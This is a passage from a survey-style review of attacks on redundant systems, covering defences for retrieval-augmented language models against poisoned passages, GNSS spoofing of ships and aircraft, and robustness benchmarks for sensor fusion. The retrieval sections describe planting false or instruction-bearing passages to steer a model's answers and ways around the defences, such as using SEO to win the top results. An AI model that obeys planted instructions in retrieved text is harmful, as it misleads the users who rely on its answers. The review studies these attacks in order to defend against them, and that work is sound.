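Xiang and colleagues mainly study an attacker who adds passages instead of choosing which ones to replace. The new passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. If the three lowest-ranked passages in the example were the irrelevant one and the two that supported the rival, an attacker who added three false passages would lose the vote three to seven.

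Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question again from these keywords alone. With ten informative answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two. A single false passage can therefore add a keyword to those kept only by repeating one that a single honest answer contains. To certify an answer, the researchers try every combination of keywords that the attacker could add and check the model's final answer for each.

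A second version, for longer texts, adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when given each passage separately. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which again limits the effect of a false passage. If no token has a clear lead, the system can choose the token that the model would write without any passages.

The main tests used ten passages from Google Search, one of which the attacker controlled. On 100 short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version with the small model Mistral-7B had 71% clean accuracy and 38% certified accuracy. The ordinary system had 69% clean accuracy and no certificates. In the multiple-choice form of the test, RobustRAG reached 81% clean accuracy and 71% certified accuracy. Without retrieval, the model answered only 8% of the short-answer questions correctly, so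 its memory was of little use for recent news.

Xiang and colleagues also tested two actual attacks, one that inserted false claims and one that inserted instructions to the model. Across the models and tasks tested, the attacks succeeded in 37 to 100% of cases against the ordinary system and in no more than 15% against RobustRAG. In the worst cases, the defence cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. With Mistral-7B, the keyword version had a short-answer accuracy of 72% under both attacks, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 38% and 72%.

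Certified accuracy fell as the number of false passages increased, and reached zero at five out of ten. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as the ordinary system.

These certificates describe performance on a test set and do not cover individual answers in use. Computing them requires the correct answer and a record of which passages are false, neither of which is available to a working chatbot. With a simple vote, however, a large enough observed lead shows that an attack did not change the winner. If the lead is five votes and at most two passages are false, the same answer would have won without the attack.

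### PRA-RAG: a bound on meaning instead of the answer

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, published in July 2026, combine the passages before the language model sees them. Their method works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

1. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three.
2. It represents each group by the embeddings of its passages and measures the angles between groups.
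3. It selects the group that has more than half of all groups within the smallest angle.
4. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the average to the language model.

The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of false passages. With eight passages, 35 of the 56 groups are clean if one passage is false, but only 20 are clean if two are, so the guarantee covers only one false passage. A vote among the eight passages could withstand three false ones if all the others agreed. The main experiments set the share of false passages at 20%, which for eight passages rounds down to one.

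The proof limits how far an attack can turn the averaged embedding, but not how the answer can change, and the answer could change even if the embedding moved very little. The limits are also loose. Under attack, the average certified angle ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero.

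The experimental results are much stronger than the proof. Tan and colleagues tested six language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, using three sets of questions and four attacks. No attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. The table compares three systems that use Mistral-7B when an attacker inserts one false passage. Natural Questions contains ordinary search queries, and HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several documents.

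| System | Natural Questions: accuracy | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG blocked more attacks, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers. With another model, Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG did better on both measures. It was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG.

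### Questions that need several passages

A model that reads each passage alone cannot answer a question that requires combining them. For example, a question about where a film's director was born may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also process passages in small groups, but one false passage then corrupts its whole group, and fewer groups are left to outvote it.

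It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy. In tests by Tan and colleagues without an attack, the ordinary system with Mistral-7B answered 55% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and RobustRAG answered 57%. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy fell from 55% for the ordinary system to 44% for RobustRAG, but it fell even more on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B answered 49% of the HotpotQA questions correctly in one of the paper's tables and 38% in another, while it lost almost no accuracy on Natural Questions. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, which would hide part of the loss.

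### False passages that agree with each other

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, point out that a defence based on agreement between documents fails if an attacker writes several false passages that support each other and resemble the honest ones. This is the document version of a coordinated attack on sensors. Their defence uses something the attacker cannot easily see, which is how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model. It measures this change by running the model on the question alone and then on the question with each passage. It then removes the part of the change that all the passages share and discards passages that lie far from the majority.

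They prove that this removes every false passage if two main conditions hold. Fewer than half of the passages must be false, and the false ones must produce internal changes that differ clearly from those the honest ones produce. The second condition assumes much of what a defender would want to prove, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false passages may not meet it. In their experiments, the defence also withstood attackers who knew the whole method but had no access to the separate model. An attacker who guessed which public model the defender used could test passages on it in advance.

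### Copied and fake sources

Every guarantee for retrieved passages depends on how many of them are false, but documents are often not independent. Suppose four of the seven passages that support the leading answer in the earlier example were copied from the same news article. An attacker who changes that article before it is copied shifts four votes at once, and the leading answer loses by three to six. The certificate for k = 2 is still correct, but it does not cover this attack because one false source has made four passages false.

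A system can count all the copies as one vote, as it can with satellite receivers that one false signal can mislead. The leading answer then has four independent sources and its rival has two. This lead of two is not greater than 2 × 1, so the vote cannot guarantee the right answer against even one false source. But grouping the passages correctly is difficult because a rewritten article may not cite its source.

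Passages can also share an error because of how the system selects them. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) found that when a question contains a false premise, a search for similar text tends to return documents that repeat it, creating an "echo chamber". A majority vote would then support the error even without an attack.

A car has a fixed set of sensors that an attacker has to compromise, but on the open web an attacker can add new channels by publishing pages under many names. Honest pages offer no protection if they rank too low, because the vote includes only the few pages that the search returns. Six false pages in the top ten are a majority, even if thousands of honest pages rank below them. Obscure questions are probably easier targets, since fewer honest pages compete for the top ten.

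Xiang and colleagues recognise that an attacker could set up websites and use search engine optimisation to push them into the top results. They assume that few of the top results will usually be malicious, because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control all of them, but an attacker needs to control only a majority. Tan and colleagues argue that large-scale poisoning would be too expensive, but they do not measure the cost. It probably varies widely between a company's internal archive, where few people can add documents, and the open web.

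Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of false passages during the search, before the vote. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two such defences. The search also has to find the relevant honest documents. *With Argus Eyes* notes that when the search misses them, the language model receives no sign that anything is missing and falls back on its memory.

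## Deployed systems: false satellite navigation signals at sea and in the air

Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented attack on redundant systems in daily use. Ships and aircraft carry satellite receivers alongside radar, compasses and other instruments, and their crews can often check their position by eye. Attackers disrupt satellite signals on busy routes, which shows how this redundancy works outside a laboratory.

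Satellite navigation has some redundancy. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time, and it usually picks up more, so one false signal would conflict with the rest. But a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna, as the engineer Todd Humphreys explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. The false signals therefore agree with each other. Jamming, by contrast, leaves a receiver with no position at all. Many reports count spoofing and jamming together as interference with GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, meaning GPS and its equivalents).

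### 31 zones of false positions at sea

Large ships and all passenger ships must broadcast their identity and GPS position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A spoofed GPS receiver passes its false position to the AIS transmitter, so the broadcasts leave a record of spoofing. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examines broadcasts that more than 367,000 vessels sent between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

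The Georgia Tech team first analysed each ship separately, using a Kalman filter to predict its next position on the assumption of steady speed and course. They treated a position report as suspect if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay on land. An episode began when at least 70% of the reports in half an hour were suspect, and ended after two hours without a suspect report.

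The team then looked for ships affected together. For each episode, they drew a line from the ship's last normal position before it to its first normal position afterward, and they marked a zone where lines from different ships repeatedly crossed. This step removed broken transmitters and ships that falsify their own positions, such as some tankers evading sanctions. The method also leaves out jamming, which causes gaps in the record instead of false tracks.

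The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the total. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. They graded the resulting 31 zones by the strength of the evidence for spoofing:

| Evidence | Zones | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing pattern and outside reports | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas |
| Spoofing pattern only | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
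| Less distinctive pattern | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Atlantic, Adriatic |

The first two rows contain the 22 zones with strong evidence of spoofing. Many of the false tracks formed circles or perfectly straight lines. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan, often when the fighting escalated, which suggests that air defences had spoofed them by accident.

The nine zones without outside reports are less certain, partly because the researchers knew each zone's location when they graded it. In the Gulf of Mexico, the strict rule for episodes identified 13 affected ships at the peak, while counting every ship with even one suspect report gave 1,196. However, the event also appeared in public US data. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) also found recurring patterns in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Haifa area. False alarms seem to be rare,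 since the Georgia Tech method flagged at most 1% of vessels in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing.

The method misses position shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on a single ship. It therefore measures crude spoofing of whole regions and would miss an adaptive attacker who moved one ship's position by a few hundred metres.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

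On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on its way from Sudan. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that three companies that analyse ship movements suspected interference, and that the operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause.

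There is good evidence that the ship received a false signal. According to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), its AIS position jumped repeatedly before the grounding, once to a place 80 kilometres inland. Raymaker and colleagues found that its false track followed a straight line whose latitude matched that of false tracks from months earlier to the fifth decimal place of a degree (about a metre). On 21 January 2025 the reported position of the bulk carrier Charmous had jumped onto such a line, and at least 11 other vessels nearby showed the same displacement at overlapping times. A fault in one ship's receiver would be very unlikely to produce these matches across ships and months.

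It is less certain that the false signal caused the grounding. Georgia Tech states that the false lines confused the navigators, but AIS data record only the ship's positions, so they cannot confirm what the crew saw or decided. No official investigation report appears to be public, and early accounts disagree about where the ship ran aground. Inside GNSS places the shoals south of Jeddah's port, while Shipping Telegraph's *MSC ANTONIA still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* cites a claims specialist who put the ship about 20 nautical miles northwest of the city. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, calls the cause jamming but describes fake signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing.

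Ships of this size carry radar and an echo sounder, which both work without satellites. Radar can show the distance to the coast but may not show a submerged shoal, so the crew would have had to plot their position from the radar distances and compare it with the chart. Lookouts may not see a submerged shoal either. An echo sounder measures the depth beneath the ship, so it may give little warning where the seabed rises steeply. A late warning is almost useless because a large ship needs one to two nautical miles to stop or turn significantly.

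It is not publicly known which of these checks the crew made. They would surely have recognised an inland position as false, but a smooth track across open water is much more believable. Inside GNSS notes that most commercial ships rely mainly on satellite positions, often without checking them against radar or landmarks.

### Two equipment faults with fuller explanations

Official investigations of two other incidents explain how a crew can overlook correct instruments. Both incidents began with faulty equipment, not an attack.

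At 2 a.m. on 22 October 2023, during a change of watch, one of the ferry Marco Polo's two GPS receivers lost its position as the ship sailed along the Swedish coast. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the electronic chart and one radar then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The other receiver still worked, but the systems would use it only if someone selected it with a switch at the back of the bridge. Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged them but took no other action.

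The chart system assumed that the ferry was drifting two degrees to the right, but it was drifting two to three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, this difference adds up to more than two nautical miles in two hours. The chart showed the ferry on its planned route east of the island of Hanö while it was passing to the west. The ferry struck a shoal at 5:13 a.m., continued at full speed and ran firmly aground at 5:24, when the crew still believed they were drifting in 30 metres of water.

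The radar picture was correct throughout, and the Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* concludes that measuring two distances on it would have shown the true position. A rescue coordinator on land could see from the AIS track that the ferry was aground and told the master, who replied that the chart showed deep water. He recognised the error only during a second call, when the coordinator asked him to check the position on a paper chart. The investigators blamed inadequate procedures and the crew's reliance on a single method of navigation. The backup calculation had turned a lost signal, which should be easier to handle than a false one, into a plausible false position.

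On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, one of a ship's three GPS units began giving wrong positions, which then appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and AIS. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* found that the pilot and bridge team had been relying on GPS alone. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. The pilot then noticed that a navigation light showed red, which marks the dangerous sector, and turned away. An electronic alert came only after the pilot had seen the light.

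A vote among the three GPS units could have rejected the faulty one, but not a false signal that reached all three. The light was useful because it did not depend on GPS. The ship was only about 1.3 kilometres closer to the reef than normal, so an attack with the same effect could easily go undetected in the Georgia Tech study.

### Advice to ships

On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency published Guidance Note 719, which warns that satellite navigation is "no longer universally available at certain locations". Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the agency wants shipowners, ports and yacht crews to review their backup plans and avoid relying entirely on GPS. Many new alternatives to GPS are unlikely to be widely available soon, so for now following the advice depends on existing instruments and skills.

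Admiralty (2025), the chart service of the UK Hydrographic Office, recommends four checks:

- Fix the ship's position from buoys or landmarks.
- Lay the radar picture over the electronic chart and look for mismatches.
- Compare the satellite position with dead reckoning.
- Compare the charted depth with the echo sounder.

Landmarks and radar can reveal a satellite position error of a few hundred metres, but only near the coast. Dead reckoning works anywhere and quickly reveals a jump of many kilometres, but not an error smaller than its own, which exceeded two nautical miles on the Marco Polo. Depth measurements help only where the seabed depth varies. These checks are weaker far from land, but the ship usually has more room for error there.

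Humphreys says that experienced crews in the Strait of Hormuz know their GPS is compromised when their track starts to circle over land, and that they can navigate by sight, by shoreline and by radar disconnected from GPS. But AIS still broadcasts the false position to other ships, so even a crew that knows its own position may receive false positions for nearby ships and have to find them by radar or by eye. Darkness makes this harder. RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026) reports that Qatar temporarily restricted sailing at night in October 2025 because of severe interference.

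### Signal loss in the air

The most complete figures for aircraft concern lost signals, not false ones. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, collects recorded flight data from its members. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives these rates:

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
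|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal losses doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then almost levelled off. This rate is not the share of flights affected, because one flight can lose the signal several times. Agence Europe's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference* reports a 220% increase in the number of losses over the same three years. If both figures come from the same data, much of that larger increase is due to a growing number of recorded flights.

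These figures mainly reflect jamming and can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may report a steady position without any loss of signal. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing but has not yet published comparable rates. It says that military forces are the largest source of deliberate, severe interference with civil aviation, and that some states have continued the interference despite requests from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO.

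In its updated advice of July 2026, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes interference as increasingly intense and sophisticated, especially near conflict zones. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. EASA considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may take longer to notice it.

### How one false signal reaches several aircraft systems

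Many aircraft systems use the satellite receiver's position or time, so a single false signal can affect instruments that seem separate. EASA and IATA list these effects, among others:

| System | Possible effect of a false position or time |
|---|---|
| Terrain warning | False order to pull up, or no warning near real terrain |
| Navigation display and flight guidance | Wrong position, ground speed or wind, and turns that nobody commanded |
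| ADS-B, which broadcasts the aircraft's position | False position for controllers and other aircraft |
| Clock, fuel calculation and flight management | Wrong times and values |
| Text messages from controllers | Rejected messages |

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map. If the satellite navigation receiver reports a false position or height, the system can issue a warning to climb when no terrain is nearby. Some crews have responded with steep climbs they had not coordinated with air traffic control. These climbs could bring them close to other aircraft, and a terrain warning takes priority over a traffic warning. Ignoring the warning is also dangerous, because it might be correct.

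Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so it can provide an independent check on satellite positions. But its errors grow over time, and on some aircraft the software corrects them with satellite positions. False positions can then enter the inertial estimate too, much as they took over the car localiser in the FusionRipper experiments. The satellite and inertial positions may then agree only because one was used to correct the other. IATA lists inertial navigation among the systems crews should use to check their position, but the check is independent only if false satellite data has not entered the inertial estimate.

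The effects can also outlast the attack. EASA warns that satellite navigation may stay unusable for the rest of the flight and a misleading position may appear later, during the approach to the airport. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

Systems that share a satellite receiver count as one channel, so when a map display, a terrain warning and an ADS-B report agree, they provide no more evidence of the aircraft's position than the receiver alone.

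### Ground beacons, controllers and crews

Older radio beacons remain the main independent source of position. One type, distance measuring equipment (DME), gives the distance to a ground station, and another, VOR, gives the direction. A distance and a direction from the same site fix the aircraft's position on the map. The instrument landing system (ILS) guides an aircraft to the runway with its own radio beams. Controllers can also locate an aircraft by radar and tell the pilot which heading to fly.

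EASA recommends that national authorities keep these beacons working and that controllers prepare to guide aircraft by radar. It advises crews to compare the satellite position with the beacons and the satellite time with other clocks. It also advises airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that the backups work and that the replacement for any broken backup does not depend on satellites. These recommendations are not mandatory.

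The backups don't cover every flight. Oceans and remote regions have few beacons and little radar, and some airports offer only satellite-based approaches. Receivers that use several satellite systems may help, but interference across all their frequencies can still block them. GPS is currently the only satellite system authorised for commercial passenger aircraft, according to the *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) by RNTF, a group that campaigns for backup navigation.

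### How often interference ends in an accident

Most ships seem to pass through satellite navigation interference safely. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026), Ramsey Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference. GPS World's *RIN report how GNSS interference harms maritime safety* reports that interference affects hundreds of vessels a day. These figures don't show how many ships came close to an accident.

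Aviation regulators also consider the immediate danger manageable. EASA did not classify the problem as an unsafe condition requiring mandatory action. In *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference* (Papageorgiou, 2026), the agency's director says short-term measures such as pilot awareness have contained the threat so far, but adds that "more needs to be done".

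It is hard to tell how much of this safety comes from redundancy, because there is no control group of similar ships or aircraft that met the same false signals without radar, beacons or trained crews. Many affected ships were probably in open water, where even a large position error may do no harm. Some received signals so obviously false that any crew would reject them. Attackers who only want to confuse drones or missiles also have no reason to make their signals convincing to a ship.

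Reporting is also uneven, because automatic flight records capture signal losses consistently, while reports of spoofing often depend on crews noticing it. The company Windward reported that ships' positions jumped by 6,300 kilometres in early 2025. Inside GNSS describes this distance as the maximum, but *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) describes it as the average.

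Outsiders also know little about how each system combines its inputs. IATA notes that the effects depend on the receiver model and on how the manufacturer connected it to the aircraft's other systems. Airbus and Boeing describe these effects in documents for their customers. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether an aircraft landed safely because the software rejected the false position, because the crew noticed it, or because the aircraft did not need satellite navigation at that moment.

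## Benchmarks: what existing tests measure and what a sound test needs

Records from ships and aircraft rarely show why a system withstood a false signal. A benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs and a scoring rule, can show more because its designers know which inputs are false. Existing benchmarks for systems with several channels mostly cover faults, bad weather and attacks on one sensor at a time. Their average scores can also hide the failures an attacker would look for.

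### Damaged, misaligned and missing signals

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, tested seven systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Three detect objects, two track objects from frame to frame, and two fill gaps in a LiDAR depth map. The researchers altered KITTI recordings in eleven ways, including rain, darkness, blur and random noise, each at three strengths. They scored each system by dividing its performance on the altered data by its performance on the original data, so 1 means no loss and 0 means complete failure.

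Rain and fog, the only two of these disturbances that affected both sensors at once, had the lowest average scores, at 0.72 and 0.29. The averages for the other nine ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Fog also changed the ranking of the three object detectors:

| Detector | Average over all eleven disturbances | Fog (its lowest score) |
|---|---|---|
| EPNet | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| FConv | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| CLOCs | 0.77 | 0.41 |

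EPNet has the best average but does worst in fog, so choosing a detector by its average alone would mean choosing the one with the worst failure.

Small errors in alignment reduced scores even more. When the researchers rotated the LiDAR by 2 degrees about one axis, no system scored above 0.06. A LiDAR delay of 0.3 seconds reduced the two trackers' scores to about 0.4, while the same delay in the camera lowered them by only 10 to 20%.

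Gao and colleagues also removed one sensor's data completely. Without LiDAR, all seven systems scored 0. Without the camera, three scored 0 and the other four scored between 0.13 and 0.58. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) also concludes that the fusion methods of the time could not cope with a LiDAR malfunction.

A system can score 0 because its design cannot use the remaining sensor alone, even when that sensor provides almost all the information the system needs. This was true of two of the systems. CLOCs normally reports an object only after matching the results of both sensors. Gao and colleagues added a direct path for confident LiDAR detections, which raised CLOCs's score without the camera from 0 to 0.94. FConv uses camera detections to decide where to search the LiDAR data. Adding a second source of guidance, computed from the LiDAR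 data, raised its score without the camera from 0 to 0.99.

Partial data can be worse than no data. One of the depth systems, MDANet, scored 0.58 without any camera image but failed when the image was missing half or three quarters of its pixels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining pixels misled it. If so, a test that only switches sensors off would miss this weakness.

### Benchmarks built from attacks on sensors

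Gao and colleagues tested seven fusion systems under disturbances chosen to imitate weather and faults. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) describes a benchmark of physical attacks, five types on LiDAR and six on cameras. It covers seven fusion models and five single-sensor models, which allows a direct comparison between the two groups that the tests by Gao and colleagues do not. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues covers cameras and radar but does not include attacks on both at once.

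*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent benchmarks, tests attacks on LiDAR that last for several seconds. It uses altered versions of 195 drives from Waymo's public data, each about 20 seconds long. Half of the tests insert a false car made of laser points recorded from a real one. The other half delete points from a sector aimed at a real car, at rates that other researchers had measured with real equipment. Each attack lasts 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and is followed by an equally long period of unaltered data.

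Eight of the nine detectors tested use only LiDAR, and the ninth, LoGoNet, also uses a camera. The table shows four of the nine. Adding a false car succeeds if the detector reports it with a box that overlaps the correct box by at least 70%. Deleting a real car succeeds if the detector reports no box that overlaps the correct one by that much. The deletion attack covers a sector 20 degrees wide. The false car stands still on the road and consists of 500 to 1,000 points.

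| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, points deleted | Real cars hidden | mAP, false car added | False cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (1 frame) | 65.7 | 62.4 | 100% | 65.2 | 32% |
| LoGoNet (1 frame and camera) | 68.6 | 64.9 | 100% | 67.9 | 37% |
| MSF (8 frames) | 74.4 | 70.7 | 99% | 74.1 | 54% |
| PTT (32 frames) | 74.9 | 71.4 | 99% | 74.9 | 50% |

The deletion attack hid nearly every target, yet mAP fell by less than 4 points. Adding false cars lowered mAP by less than 1 point, and did not lower it at all for PTT. The drops are small because mAP covers every object in every frame, while each attack involves one car and about half of the frames contain no attack. If the hidden car has stopped directly ahead, missing it matters more than all the correct detections around it.

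LoGoNet failed even though the attack changed only the LiDAR data and left the camera images intact. The strict overlap rule may explain part of this, since it also counts as a failure any case where the model detects the car but places it a metre away.

The nine detectors ranked in almost opposite order for the two kinds of attack. Those that did better on ordinary data usually resisted deletion better but accepted more false cars. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method in which developers paste recorded cars into other scenes to create more examples. This closely resembles the false-car attack, so the detector may learn to accept cars that do not fit their surroundings. When the researchers gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied, deletion attacks became slightly less successful, but false-car attacks became more successful in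 five of six tests. On a benchmark that tested only deletion, this change would have looked like an improvement.

Widening the attacked sector sometimes weakened the attack. The equipment deletes all of the points in a 20-degree sector but only about 90% in a 60-degree sector, so the share of cars hidden from the PTT detector fell from 99% to 50%. A benchmark that tested only the widest sector would have made PTT look much safer than it is.

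Attacks also had different effects when they started and when they ended. In one deletion test on a version of CenterPoint that combines four frames, the attack hid about 47% of the cars in the first false frame and about 90% once all four frames were false. When the newest frame was true again, the rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three were still false. The detector relied mainly on the newest frame, which limited the protection it got from older frames but let it recover quickly.

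Zhang and colleagues have not yet checked their rankings against physical attacks on a real sensor.

### Recorded attacks on receivers and water plants

Researchers can test satellite navigation receivers with real signals, either recorded or live. TEXBAT, from the University of Texas at Austin, is a set of recorded spoofing attacks for replay to a receiver. Jammertest is an annual event in northern Norway where participants expose their equipment to live jamming and spoofing. Real signals include details that a simulation may omit. But a recording does not change in response to the defence under test, and it can test fusion only if it also includes data from the vehicle's other sensors, such as inertial sensors or a camera.

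Water plants have more channels. The SWaT dataset contains readings from a small treatment plant in Singapore, built for research, during normal operation and a series of attacks. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) describes a detector that found 29 of the 36 attacks with a physical effect, four more than an earlier method. The scoring rule accepts any alarm up to 15 minutes after an attack ends. The shortest attack lasted 2 minutes, so an alarm 17 minutes after it began would count as much as an immediate one. The rule allows for the lasting effects of attacks on such plants, but the score does not show whether an alarm came in time to prevent damage.

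Recorded attacks also don't include attackers who try to hide. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested such attacks on WADI, a working water distribution system. They installed a detector that read 62 sensors every ten seconds and compared the last five minutes with learned normal behaviour. In seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes.

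The researchers then tampered with the plant in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes, and the detector caught four of them. When they also falsified the sensor readings to conceal the tampering, using either of two methods to choose the false readings, it caught none. The detector's score against unconcealed tampering therefore did not predict how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. Erba and Tippenhauer continued this work in *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), which covers detectors that learn a plant's behaviour from data rather than from equations.

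*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a related benchmark for text, which tests whether a model can detect if several agreeing measurements are true or tampered with.

### What 48 studies leave untested

The same gaps appear in research on attacks. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found only seven that test attacks on systems with sensor fusion. In some of those seven, the attacker manipulates a single sensor. They cite just four studies in which an attacker deceives several sensors in a coordinated way.

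Only 15 of the 48 studies include tests in the physical world, and fewer cover varied weather and light. Most of the rest rely on a few datasets, such as KITTI, or on simulators that don't reproduce heavy rain or the details of a laser attack.

Khan and colleagues also criticise the short duration of the tests. They are concerned with attacks such as malicious software that slowly corrupts a LiDAR's calibration over a car's years of service, and none of the 48 studies appears to cover attacks on that timescale. Their claim that no study examines an attack that degrades perception gradually is too strong, however, because their own list includes the work of Shen and colleagues, whose false satellite positions pushed a car off course over tens of seconds.

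Researchers give several reasons for the gaps in existing benchmarks. An attack on several sensors needs expensive, precisely synchronised equipment, and academic researchers rarely have access to the fusion software in commercial cars. Road tests require a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented vehicle. The work also combines signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and few research groups cover all three.

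The problem extends beyond cars. *Safety in Embodied AI*, which draws on more than 500 papers about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked challenges.

### What a sound test has to include

A test should first define the attacker's budget: how many channels the attacker controls (k), what the attacker may do to them, and what the attacker knows. If a single action can affect several sensors, they should count as one group. The budget can also be physical, like the permitted movements of the car ahead in *COMMIT*.

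Testers should then attack every set of channels that the budget allows. A benchmark that attacks only one sensor could reward a kind of training that often made models more vulnerable to attacks on the other sensor in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

If cameras, LiDAR and radar are treated as three groups, testers have three single groups and three pairs to test. A Waymo car has 23 of these sensors, and treating each one separately would give 253 pairs and 1,771 sets of three. The 300-bus power grid has about 66 billion sets of four meters, so testers would have to calculate the weakest sets from the grid's structure, as the security index does.

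Testers also need to optimise each attack against the system under test, since random noise can miss a weakness like the one Cheng and colleagues exploited with a printed patch. If the system has a defence, the attacker should know it and try to get around it. Tests should also cover attacks with different aims, since *ATLAS* found that resistance to hidden cars tends to conflict with resistance to false ones.

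When k is 2 or more, the test must include coordinated attacks whose false reports are physically consistent and agree with each other. A false car should have the same position and speed in every compromised channel and should block the laser pulses that would otherwise pass through it. Khan and colleagues tried a simple version by adding a false pedestrian to both the camera image and the LiDAR data of a recorded scene. The model gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They also list effects that such editing leaves out, including the loss of laser power over distance, the infrared filters in car cameras and the exact timing of the laser pulses.

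An attack should begin after a period of true data, continue long enough for errors to build up, and then stop so that testers can measure recovery. The right length depends on the system. Attacks of 3.2 seconds suit detectors that store at most 32 frames, but most of the attacks by Shen and colleagues took much longer to work. If the system steers, the test needs a simulator or a real vehicle rather than a recording, so that steering changes what the sensors record next.

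Finally, the test should let the system use its fallback, such as slowing down or switching to another source of position. It must also penalize fallback use, or a car that never moves would get a perfect score. Testers can report how often the system stays safe and how often it completes its task, with and without an attack.

### Five scores

A single number cannot describe all this, but five scores cover most of what a user needs to know.

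**Task loss as k grows.** Let P₀ be the system's score without an attack, and P(S) its lowest score when the attacker controls the set of channels S. The worst result for k channels is

W(k) = the smallest P(S) over all permitted sets S of k channels,

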